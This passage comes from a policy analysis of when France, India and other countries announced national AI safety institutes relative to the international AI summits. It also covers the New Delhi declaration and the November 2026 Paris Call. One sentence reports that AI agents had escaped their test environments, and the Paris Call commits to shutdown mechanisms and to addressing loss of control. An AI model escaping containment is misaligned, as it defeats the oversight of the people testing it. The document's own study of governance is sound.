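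The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance, written for independent evaluators as well as governments, covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's capabilities. The members planned to work next on testing AI agents. Individual institutes also published papers on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model. INESIA advised evaluators with little money or time to start from the decision that a test should inform.

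India had not joined by then. The February statement lists only the ten founding members, although they were about to meet at India's summit in New Delhi. The July account in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten. Germany was not yet a separate member, but its joint statements with Britain and France indicate that it intends its institute to join.

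## The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026

India hosted the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi, and was the first developing country to host one. The government planned it for 16 to 20 February 2026, but it ran a day longer. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, puts attendance at about 300,000 people, with delegations from more than 80 countries and about 20 national leaders.

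India co-chaired the Paris summit, which France hosted. India's IT ministry, MeitY, ran the New Delhi summit under the IndiaAI Mission, the same programme that was supposed to house the safety institute. The government was unlikely to get a better chance to show the institute to the world.

### Seven themes and $110 billion from one company

The organisers chose three principles, or *sutras* (people, planet and progress), and set up seven working groups, or *chakras*. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a background paper published eight days before the opening, lists the groups' subjects as skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy-efficient and resilient systems, access to AI resources, and economic development. Safety therefore shared one of the seven themes with trust, much as it had shared one of five in Paris.

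The biggest announcements were again investments. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, said it was ready to spend $110 billion over seven years on data centres and a nationwide computing network, almost as much as Macron had announced for the whole of France a year earlier. The Tata Group partnered with OpenAI and planned to start with 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, which could later grow to a gigawatt. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had promised India a combined ₹5.65 lakh crore, or more than $60 billion, but the government was citing those plans before the summit opened, so they don't count as results of it.

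The Indian start-up Sarvam also launched a large language model at the summit, with 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Within a year, India had made visible progress on both the computing power and the Indian models that Vaishnaw had announced alongside the safety institute.

### A declaration without the word "safety"

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the summit declaration with 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it. So did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

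Because all of these governments had to accept the text, it was bound to be undemanding. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the participants mostly "take note of" projects or "recognize" them. They don't promise to do anything by a particular date.

The declaration deals with safety in two short paragraphs under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group's name had been "Safe and Trusted AI", so the drafters replaced "Safe" with "Secure". Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the declaration. The participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also agree that it remains important to better understand the "potential security aspects".

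The New Delhi declaration doesn't name any specific danger. It also leaves out information integrity and the earlier summits, which even the Paris statement had mentioned. Rai describes the declaration as a shared commitment to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a more favorable description than its wording supports.

The one concrete result on safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a platform that collects technical resources, tools, benchmarks and examples of good practice. Anyone can use the material and adapt it to local conditions. The platform comes with a guidance note, and both are voluntary. The platform is a sensible idea for countries that can't afford to develop their own tests, and India's 13 existing safety projects could in time contribute some of the tools. But users still need staff and computers to run the tests, and the platform can't give them access to models that companies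 haven't released. The declaration doesn't specify who will run the platform, pay for it or check the quality of its contents.

All ten founding members of the International Network endorsed the declaration, but it doesn't mention the network, even though the members had published a joint statement on evaluation just before the summit. The declaration does take note of the similarly named "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which exists to help researchers use AI in their work. Since the drafters included that network, they seem to have deliberately left out the one that tests models.

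### The institute at India's own summit

India doesn't seem to have presented its safety institute as a result of the summit. The Press Information Bureau's background paper said India "is establishing" the institute and listed it last of three safety efforts, after the funded projects and a proposed programme for informal workers. The paper also repeated the national guidelines' recommendation that the institute have adequate resources. The institute is missing from the declaration and from Rai's long list of achievements. Rai does report new research partnerships on AI safety and cybersecurity, but doesn't name any. An official may have brought up the institute in one of the many sessions.

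The unfinished central office can explain only part of why India did not launch the institute at the summit. Work did not have to be finished to be announced there, since the most prominent result was a seven-year plan by Reliance. India could have announced a director or a budget for the institute. The government apparently had more attractive things to present to the 300,000 attendees and the world's AI companies.

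No other government appears to have announced an institute for the summit either. Singapore, which already had one, brought two other projects, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). One was the science network, which it had prepared with India and Canada. The other was a second international meeting of AI safety researchers, planned for later in the year, on the risks of AI agents. The first meeting, in 2025, had brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and produced a shared list of research priorities. A second meeting was probably more useful to the field than another half-built institute, but it was a modest contribution to such a large event.

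### Development and access first

Indian officials would dispute that this amounts to neglect. They see AI as a way to bring services to people whom the state and the market have served badly. The Press Information Bureau's examples include a chatbot that answers more than 20,000 questions a day from farmers in 11 regional languages, and a translation platform that handles 36 languages in writing and 22 in speech. The bureau also cites an estimate that AI could widen access to services for India's 490 million informal workers. For a government with those priorities, AI is most likely to fail by never reaching most of the population, or by reaching them in a language they can't read.

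Rai, a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, writes that the earlier summits had concentrated on frontier risks and that New Delhi widened the agenda to include the concerns of developing countries, such as skills, technology transfer and a fair share of the benefits. He is plainly sympathetic to the hosts, but he also thinks that ethical guidelines now have to become enforceable standards, a step the declaration doesn't attempt.

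Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, extended the argument at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports him as saying that developing countries must close the "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. In other words, a country without chips, data or trained staff can attend a meeting on AI risk, but it has to rely on others to tell it what the models do.

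This is a good argument for putting access at the centre of a summit with 90 countries, but a much weaker one for leaving out testing, because most of these countries also lack the capacity to test models. An institute that could test foreign models in Tamil or Swahili would serve both development and safety, and India had announced roughly that kind of institute in January 2025.

### The Paris Call

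Nine months after the New Delhi summit, Macron invited political leaders, company heads and researchers to talks on the safety of advanced AI. About 50 people took part on 9 November 2026, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The talks were smaller than the AI summits and separate from that series. They took place on the first day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference, and produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

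Macron had spent his main speech at the 2025 summit on investment. By the time of the Paris Call, he was warning of "real risks to our collective security", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Between the two events, AI agents had escaped from their test environments and the UN Security Council had held a meeting on AI. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists the earlier work it builds on, including the companies' safety commitments from Seoul and a G7 meeting in Evian, but omits the 2025 Paris summit and the New Delhi summit.

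The Call also names the dangers that the New Delhi declaration omitted. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyber-attacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks and test results. The repository sounds much like the Trusted AI Commons, and nobody explained how the two would relate.

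### Testing "where appropriate" and alerts without a deadline

The full text is in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Companies that develop frontier models commit to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks
- support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
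- build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use

The sentence promising outside testing contains two qualifications that weaken it. The second is that the testing should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can therefore carry on as before, and one that doesn't can decide that testing isn't appropriate. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but that only matters in countries whose authorities have set some.

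The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. They will also explore whether a "cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadline for OpenAI, one of the signatories, to report another breach like the one in Australia.

Governments made one firmer promise, to offer secure channels through which employees can report serious risks without retaliation. But the Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and no shared limit beyond which a model would be too dangerous to train or release. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. That is hard to dispute on the text alone, although the Call is still much more specific about danger than anything governments signed at the previous two summits.

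The signatories of the Paris Call don't assign the institutes a role. They recognise that the International Network can help make evaluation methods and results comparable and available to more countries, which is more recognition than the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration gave it. But they don't name any national institute, including France's own INESIA. An institute could act as one of the "qualified independent evaluators", but so could a private testing company. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists independent public assessment of advanced models first among Macron's aims. He already had a public body for that purpose in INESIA, and it would have been natural for the Call to say so.

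### Who signed

Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the text remained open to new endorsements, which explains why other counts differ. The Dutch government's list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies.

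India is on neither list. Germany, which had announced its own institute ten weeks earlier, and China are also absent from both. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, did not sign either.

| Country | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
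| France | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| United States | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

All five countries accepted the text with the least to say about safety. Only France and Britain accepted the one with the most.

It is unclear why India stayed out, or whether France asked it to sign. India was still willing to join other international AI agreements. A week later, it signed a declaration with the United States and eight other countries on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). That agreement concerned access to critical technology, which had been India's main interest all along.

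### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, announced the dates in July 2026. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss want to emphasise the participation of developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses.

The Swiss government settled the outline of the 2027 Geneva summit in August. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will put the plans into practice. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the expected cost as about six million francs.

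The outline does not mention safety institutes, and Switzerland is not a member of the International Network. The summit could still take up testing under its second priority, and Gianotti's scientific background might help with that. Rösti's expectations are limited. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026), he welcomed international governance of AI provided it stayed "minimal".

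## Were the two announcements made for the summit?

No government seems to have prepared a new safety institute for the New Delhi summit or the Paris Call, which makes the two announcements of January 2025 look more unusual. Saying that France and India made them "for the summit" could mean two things, though. A government may create an institute because of a summit, or it may want the institute anyway and only time the announcement for the summit. France spent a year preparing INESIA, so it is unlikely to have created the institute for the summit, but officials could still have held back the announcement until January.

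### The five tests

| Test | France | India |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 10 days before the opening | 11 days before the opening |
| Stated link | None at the launch; "on the eve of" the summit, according to the minister in March | None |
| Display by the hosts | A press kit for the French public and a project with Chile, but no place in Macron's speech to investors | No mention in Modi's speeches |
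| Readiness | Four working bodies and two supervisors, but no agency to handle the money | Eight funded projects, but no director, budget or central office |
| Follow-through | Slow start, then guidance for evaluators and a research programme in 2026 | 13 projects, with the central office still missing in October 2026 |

Both countries pass the test of timing, and neither clearly passes any of the others.

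Officials said very little about why they chose their dates. The French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, came closest with her remark in March, but she only described the timing. Campus France, which had no part in the decision, linked INESIA to the week of events around the summit, writing that it "has been set up in this promising context". In the press kit of the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, the ecology ministry links its work on energy-saving AI to the summit. The entry on INESIA contains no such link, although the committee met only four days before the summit opened.

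Australia's internal papers are an example of better evidence, since they show that officials noted which events would coincide with their announcement. Someone could request the equivalent papers from France and India, as both have laws on access to official documents.

French officials were sometimes open about preparing work for the summit. In November 2024 the national investment plan launched 35 "Convergence IA" challenges, and applicants sent in more than 100 proposals within four working days. On 10 February France 2030 (2025) published the results "on the occasion of" the summit, listed ten major *livrables* (deliverables) and invited visitors to see the work at the Grand Palais. At least two of the challenges had not properly started. One of the ten deliverables was a new ranking of the security of AI systems, which is close to INESIA's field. INESIA's absence from the list means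 little, because the list covered only the challenges. But the challenges show that when the French state wanted deliverables for the summit, it set a deadline, called the results deliverables and exhibited them.

The exhibits also included a flood-risk tool from CivicDataLab, an Indian group. It appears to be the same group that has one of the Indian institute's eight safety grants, for auditing algorithms. If so, one of the institute's partners exhibited in Paris, but with a different project from the one its grant funds.

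Sorbonne University's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* (2025) advertised an official side event on 11 February about the role of AI safety institutes, which was an obvious place to present INESIA. The French AI safety group CeSIA, rather than the government, initiated the event. The organisers listed the British institute as a participant, but INESIA only "subject to change". If the government had created INESIA to show it to foreign guests, it would presumably have made sure that the institute attended. By contrast, ANSSI, one of INESIA's members, presented months of cybersecurity work under the summit's trust theme, according to its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025).

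How ready each institute was is harder to interpret. India had so little in place that something other than the institute's progress probably set the date, but that could have been a domestic event rather than the summit. France had the people and laboratories but no way to spend the money, as might happen if officials finished the technical preparation and then rushed the administrative work. What each government did afterward is weaker evidence of motive, because governments are often slow to carry out projects they sincerely want.

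### How surprising were the dates?

If each government had been equally likely to announce its institute on any day of the year, the chance of a given announcement falling in the 11 days before the summit would be 11/365, or about 3 per cent. If the two dates were also independent, the chance of both falling in that period would be (11/365)², or about 0.09 per cent (roughly one in 1,100), which would make coincidence look very unlikely.

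The calculation badly overstates the case, partly because nobody chose the 11-day window in advance. The window is the gap between the Indian announcement and the summit, so it comes from the dates being tested. With a four-week window, the chance rises to 7.7 per cent for one country and about 0.6 per cent for both.

The announcements were also more likely on some days than on others. By January the French bodies had been preparing for a year, and the Indian ministry had held its consultation and answered questions in parliament. Suppose that each government was going to announce its institute at some point in a particular 90-day period that included the window. The chance that a given announcement fell in the window is then 11/90, or 12 per cent, and the chance that both did is 1.5 per cent. This small change in the assumptions makes the coincidence more than 16 times as likely.

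Multiplying the two chances is also valid only if the dates have no common cause, and there are several possible ones. DeepSeek's model alarmed both governments in late January, and both had watched other countries set up institutes during 2024. In the extreme case, where whatever moved one government was certain to move the other, the chance for both dates is the same as for one, which is 3 per cent in the original calculation and 12 per cent in the revised one. But the common cause could be the summit itself, so this objection rules out the multiplication without ruling out the idea that the summit set the dates.

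Finally, people study this pair of announcements because they coincided. If ten governments each announced an institute on a random day of the same year, the chance that at least two announcements would fall in the window is about 3.5 per cent, nearly forty times the original figure. But that correction overstates the probability of a coincidence, because France and India co-chaired the summit and anyone looking for summit deliverables would have started with them.

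These figures alone don't give the probability that the timing was accidental, which also depends on how likely the dates would be if officials had been aiming at the summit. Suppose a government with that aim would announce in those 11 days half the time, since it might prefer to wait for the summit itself, and a government without it would do so 12 per cent of the time. Each date then makes the odds of a deliberate choice about four times as high. The inputs are guesses, but they indicate the rough size of the effect. An increase of that size is enough to take the idea seriously, but other evidence could easily outweigh it.

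### The summit as a deadline

Macron's aims for the summit, as well as the dates, suggest that France announced its institute for the event. Five days before the summit opened, Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action* that Macron hoped to use it to promote French leadership on AI in Europe and internationally. The summit series had begun with AI safety, and its first host had launched a safety institute. France would have looked odd claiming leadership without one, especially beside Britain, the United States and Japan, which already had them.

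The hosts could also have coordinated their announcements. Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, had run the summit's governance group with a French diplomat, so each side could easily have known the other's plans.

The hosts hardly used the institutes at the summit, which counts against the idea that they announced them in order to present them there. French officials may still have wanted INESIA to exist by the time of the summit, even if they didn't need to feature it. This is an inference, but it fits both the date of the announcement and INESIA's small role at the summit.

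The summit explains India's announcement less well than France's, since neither Ashwini Vaishnaw in New Delhi nor Modi in Paris linked the institute to the summit. There is no public evidence that the two governments coordinated their dates.

### Promises made in Seoul

In *The AI Race*, a lawyer's account of the summit, De Giovanni (2025) wrote that France had "fulfilled its commitments made at the Seoul Summit" by opening its institute, INESIA, and co-chairing the Paris meeting. In the Seoul Statement of Intent (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), France and other participants had called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" and commended the creation of government-backed institutions.

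The statement did not oblige France to create anything, but a non-binding promise can still put pressure on a government that is about to host the other signatories. France also belonged to the International Network but had only a loose arrangement between two laboratories to represent it there. Chappaz linked INESIA to the network in March, telling deputies that the institute was part of work that governments had formalised internationally through their safety institutes.

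This is a good explanation of why France wanted an institute with a recognisable name, but it explains the date only if France expected others to check at the summit. Australia signed the same statement and waited until November 2025, although De Giovanni names it among the countries that already had an institute. Germany waited until 2026. The promise alone evidently created no urgency, and France, unlike those two countries, had a summit to host.

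The AI Knowledge Consortium sees India's domestic AI strategy as closely aligned with the Paris summit, but India had promised less than France. It had not signed the Statement of Intent and had no seat in the network. If the government announced the institute in order to join, it did not follow up very actively, since India was still not a member in July 2026.

### Work that was ready anyway

Both governments may simply have finished enough of the work to announce their institutes. For France the evidence is strong. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), Chappaz said at her March hearing that the government had begun to work on AI security as soon as the technology emerged and the EU adopted its AI Act. She said INESIA's members could check models against the Act, among other tasks. The Institut Montaigne was already pressing for an evaluation centre before the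 Paris summit had a programme. France would have needed people who could test AI systems for regulators even if another country had hosted the summit.

The AI Act could also explain the timing. As De Giovanni noted, its first provisions came into force on 2 February 2025, which was two days after Chappaz's announcement and much closer to it than the summit was. But those provisions mostly banned certain uses of AI, while INESIA was meant to supply test methods for high-risk systems, whose requirements would apply only later. None of the French officials quoted at the launch gave 2 February as a reason. The Act therefore explains why France needed INESIA much better than it explains why France announced it that week. The near match also shows how easy it is to find a significant date close to any announcement.

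The preparation was still somewhat connected to the summits. LNE and Inria announced their evaluation centre the day after the Seoul summit closed, when everyone in the field knew that Paris would be next. Without the series, France might have built up its testing capacity more slowly. If so, the summits as a whole are part of the reason INESIA exists, even if the Paris meeting was not the reason.

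India had spent less time preparing its institute, and the preparation was less complete. Besides its consultation on the institute, the ministry was collecting comments in January on a report about AI governance guidelines. The AI Knowledge Consortium held a workshop on that report on 22 January. Since the ministry was already working on AI governance, it would probably have announced some kind of institute during 2025 even without the summit. But the institute had no director or budget, so the ministry can't have chosen 30 January because the institute was ready.

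### DeepSeek and the Indian budget

The best explanation for the date of India's announcement is that Vaishnaw had the results of the chip tender to announce and DeepSeek had made governments' AI plans newsworthy. Deccan Chronicle's *India plans foundational AI model* reported at the time that India's move came just as DeepSeek was attracting attention.

The Indian announcements may also have been made with the budget in mind. The finance minister presented it on 1 February, two days after Vaishnaw's event, and it gave the IndiaAI Mission ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, according to the AI Knowledge Consortium. The Mission had spent so little in the previous year that the government had cut its allocation by more than two thirds, to ₹173 crore. The new allocation was more than eleven times that reduced sum, so the ministry had good reason to show that its programme was making progress. No official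 gave this as a motive, so it too is an inference, but it explains the long list of announcements at least as well as the Paris summit does.

Even unfinished, a safety institute supported Vaishnaw's pitch at the industrial event, because he was promoting India as a trustworthy source of AI as well as of cheap computing. The Press Information Bureau reported his view that India was a trusted nation and could become a more reliable source of "ethical AI solutions". Many people were worried at the time about what DeepSeek did with their data, and he promised security checks before India hosted the company's model.

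DeepSeek can explain only part of the Indian announcement. The chip tender and the idea of the institute were both months old, so the Chinese model can at most have raised the profile of the event and encouraged the minister to include everything he had to announce. DeepSeek does not explain the French announcement well either. Prime Minister François Bayrou opened his editorial with it but did not present INESIA as an answer to Chinese competition.

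### Different answers for France and India

France probably chose the date of INESIA's creation with the summit in mind, or at least treated the summit as a deadline, but it probably did not create the institute for the summit. The government had already had the four bodies, an old promise to its partners and a need for testing under European law for months. What had changed by the end of January was that the summit was near. This judgement could be wrong, because the AI Act and ordinary delays in the ministries might have led France to act that same week anyway.

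India's ministry also seems to have wanted an institute for its own reasons, and these explain the date of the announcement better than the summit does. Vaishnaw's office must have known that Modi was about to co-chair an AI summit, and this may have been one more reason to include the institute in Vaishnaw's list. But even without the summit, the chips, DeepSeek and the budget would probably have led to a press event on much the same day. If the summit were the only reason, it is hard to see why the institute would have been third on a list of four and then gone unmentioned in the prime minister's speeches.

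### A safety institute before a summit that played safety down

It is strange that the hosts announced safety institutes just before a summit at which they said so little about safety. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, called the event a successful fundraiser but thought that safety had suffered. CSIS observed that the leaders preferred to talk about action and faster progress. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the final statement, which it considered extremely vague.

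France may have wanted to fulfil an old promise before the summit. By announcing INESIA on 31 January, the government could tell its partners that it had an institute and then spend the summit on data centres. This would explain why it didn't wait ten days to make the announcement at the Grand Palais, and why Macron didn't return to the subject in front of the investors. There is no direct evidence for this motive, but it fits the sequence of events well.

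The hosts might also have wanted an answer ready for critics who thought they were abandoning safety. If so, they didn't use it. Chappaz brought up INESIA in March only because a deputy asked.

A more mundane explanation is that different parts of the French state handled the institute and the summit. INESIA came from the economy ministry and the prime minister's security secretariat. Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy, helped to prepare the summit, and the summit's general secretariat handled the press from a foreign ministry address. Consistent with this, the institute appeared in the prime minister's press kit but not in the president's speech. Chappaz worked on both, so the separation was not complete, but officials who spend a year preparing a summit tend to present their own projects first.

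Chappaz may not have seen a contradiction between the institute and the investment. In an interview quoted in Chris O'Brien's newsletter on French technology, she called the summit a historic opportunity to make France and Europe central to "responsible AI", and said the challenge was to show that technological performance and respect for human values were compatible. She had argued at the launch that safety testing was mainly a way to build trust in AI. If so, an institute and €109 billion of investment belong to the same policy. The people who found the combination strange mostly wanted the institutes to deal with catastrophic risks, which the French government had never made INESIA's main purpose.

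In India, the same ministry was responsible for the institute and much of the work on the summit, so divisions within the government are a weaker explanation there. But the Indian announcement is also less puzzling, because Vaishnaw was speaking to a domestic audience and may not have been thinking about the tone of the Paris summit.

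## Why institute announcements stopped gathering around summits

France probably chose its announcement date with the Paris summit in mind, though India probably didn't. Both countries announced their institutes within two weeks of the summit, and no country has announced one that close to a summit since. Whether that counts as a change depends on which bodies and dates one includes.

### Ten institutes and four summits

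The table covers only national institutes, so it leaves out the EU's AI Office, China's coalition of universities and laboratories, and Kenya, which joined the International Network without an institute. Each date is when the government first publicly announced the institute, and distance is measured from that date to the nearest day of the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summit. The Paris Call of November 2026 doesn't count as a summit because Macron held those talks outside the series.

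Some dates are known only to the month, so the table gives a range of days. Araujo and colleagues supply the dates for the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore. The November 2024 launch dates for Canada and South Korea come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned online compilation, and are less certain. For Japan and South Korea, the table uses the month the institute was founded, and either government may have announced its plans earlier.

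| Country | Announced | Nearest summit | Days away | Start of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley | 0 | At once, from an existing taskforce |
| United States | November 2023 | Bletchley | 0–28 | By autumn 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 (founding) | Bletchley or Seoul | 82–100 | February 2024 |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | Seoul | 44 | November 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Seoul | 0–20 | At once, in an existing centre |
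| South Korea | November 2024 (founding) | Paris | 72–101 | November 2024 |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Paris | 11 | Central office unfinished in October 2026 |
| France | 31 January 2025 | Paris | 10 | At once, in existing bodies |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | New Delhi | 83 | Planned for February 2026 |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | New Delhi | 107 | Core running by early August 2026 |

Five of the eight countries that announced institutes before the Paris summit did so within four weeks of a summit. The two that acted later, Australia and Germany, did not. Summits may have come to matter less, but ten cases are very few. If summits mattered just as much after Paris as before, and five of the ten announcements were always going to fall near one, the chance that neither of the last two would do so is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 per cent.

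The summits also grew further apart. Seoul opened 201 days after Bletchley closed, Paris 264 days after Seoul, and New Delhi 370 days after Paris. Geneva will open 485 days after New Delhi. About 28 per cent of the days between Bletchley and Seoul were within four weeks of a summit, compared with 15 per cent between Paris and New Delhi and 12 per cent between New Delhi and Geneva. If two governments each picked an announcement date at random, one in each of the last two gaps, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that neither date fell within four weeks of a summit.

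So the later dates are roughly what one would expect if governments had ignored the summits, and the early ones need explaining. About a quarter of the days between Bletchley and Paris were near a summit. If the eight announcements had fallen on random days, five or more would have been near a summit only about 3 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because the announcements weren't independent.

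A different counting rule can remove most of the pattern. Counting launches instead of announcements excludes India. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists India among the countries that have established an institute, but an announcement and 13 research grants don't amount to one. The same rule moves Australia next to a summit, because its officials planned to have the institute operational in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi meeting, though the timing was probably a coincidence. Widening the window to 90 days also brings Australia in, but then almost half of all days between Paris and New Delhi count as "near a summit".

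### Most willing governments already had one

Eight countries announced or founded an institute in the 15 months up to the Paris summit, and only two more did so in the 22 months after it. One possible explanation is that most governments with the money and the interest had already acted. If so, the two latecomers should be poorer or less interested than the first eight.

Australia and Germany don't fit that description. Both are rich, and both had supported the idea in Seoul well before they acted on it.

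Other countries may still set up institutes. In September 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he wanted the Netherlands to have one, as other European countries did (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, 2026). Two days earlier, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a similar demand from researchers in computing and law. They doubted that a global pact to restrain AI was achievable and wanted better oversight at home and a stronger voice abroad.

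A shortage of candidates would also make announcements rarer without moving them away from summits. The explanation works better if it is limited to hosts. Three of the five early announcements near a summit came from a country that was hosting or co-chairing it (Britain, France and India). The only summit since Paris was hosted by India, which had already announced its institute, so no host since then has needed to announce one.

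South Korea does not clearly fit this narrower version, since it hosted a summit in May 2024 but founded its institute that November. It would fit if its government had promised the institute at the summit. Switzerland, which Wählisch does not list among the countries with an institute, will be a better test when it hosts a summit in June 2027. If hosting prompts governments to found institutes, the Swiss government should announce one by then.

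### Less credit for the host

Hosts may have had less reason to showcase institutes once summits were about investment and access to AI, because a testing body would earn them less credit than a data centre. If so, we would expect hosts to give their institutes little attention from Paris onwards, and governments to stop timing new ones for the summits.

The first half of that prediction was largely correct. France and India barely mentioned their institutes in Paris, and India did not launch its own in New Delhi. The Paris summit was a poor place to promote a new safety institute. According to RUSI's commentary, banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme also left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

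The dates fit this explanation less well, because France and India both announced their institutes after the agenda had changed. They may have been finishing plans made before the change, which is plausible for France but less so for India. A loss of credit for hosts also explains little about Australia and Germany, which have never hosted one of these summits.

If the agenda matters, governments that return to safety should find institutes attractive again. The Dutch case shows some sign of this. Jetten spoke a week before the Netherlands planned to hold talks on stricter AI rules beside the UN General Assembly (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN*, 2026). On 22 September the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The leaders also raised the possibility of an international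 oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

RUSI's commentary had suggested splitting future summits into a frontier-risk track and a public-interest track or, failing that, creating a new forum for risk. The September call and the Paris Call came close to creating such a forum. Governments may have begun to time safety announcements for these meetings instead, and a count limited to the old summit series would miss them. But Jetten had only expressed support for an institute, and one prime minister's remark is weak evidence of a new cluster of announcements.

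According to Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026), the Dutch cabinet sent parliament a 28-page letter on AI on 6 November. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) lists the plan's three areas of spending as safety, infrastructure and help for smaller firms. If an institute came out of that letter, the letter's date would place its announcement three days from a summit if the Paris Call counts as one, and 227 days from the nearest summit otherwise.

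### Britain and the United States drop the word "safety"

Britain invented both the institute and the summit, and launched them together. Araujo and colleagues write that the process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes. Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June, so the label lost its two main sponsors. This would likely lead to fewer new institutes, under other names, and less effort to present them at summits.

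The word "safety" became less common in names. The International Network dropped it in December 2025. In May 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the group would now work on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote American AI technology. Germany's institute has "security" in its name, and sources differ on whether the name also includes "safety".

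Australia is a counterexample, since it announced an "AI Safety Institute" after both renamings. Britain changed its institute's name but kept promoting the institute model. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* suggests that the new British name may have marked a shift in focus from existential risk to more mundane but urgent dangers, such as AI helping people make weapons. Such a shift could well make it easier to persuade a finance or interior ministry to support an institute.

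The British institute also became more impressive. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

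Pralle and colleagues describe the British institute as an inspiration for the German one. Most of the German funding proposals they cite are modelled on the British institute's £66 million a year, and range from €60 million to at least €75 million. The renamings therefore can't have deterred Germany. At most, they removed the two governments with the strongest interest in linking new institutes to summits.

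### The Network's own meetings

The institutes began holding their own meetings in November 2024. If these had replaced the summits as the place to present a new institute, we would expect announcements to fall close to the dates of those meetings.

Several countries launched or announced their institutes close to a meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Canada and South Korea launched theirs in November 2024, the month the Network first met in San Francisco. Australia announced its institute nine days before the meeting in San Diego. All three dates are closer to a Network meeting than to any summit.

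Australian officials chose their announcement date around domestic events and saw San Diego as a bonus. Germany's dates, 8 June and 31 August, are weeks before and after the Network's July meeting in Seoul. India has never been a member of the Network.

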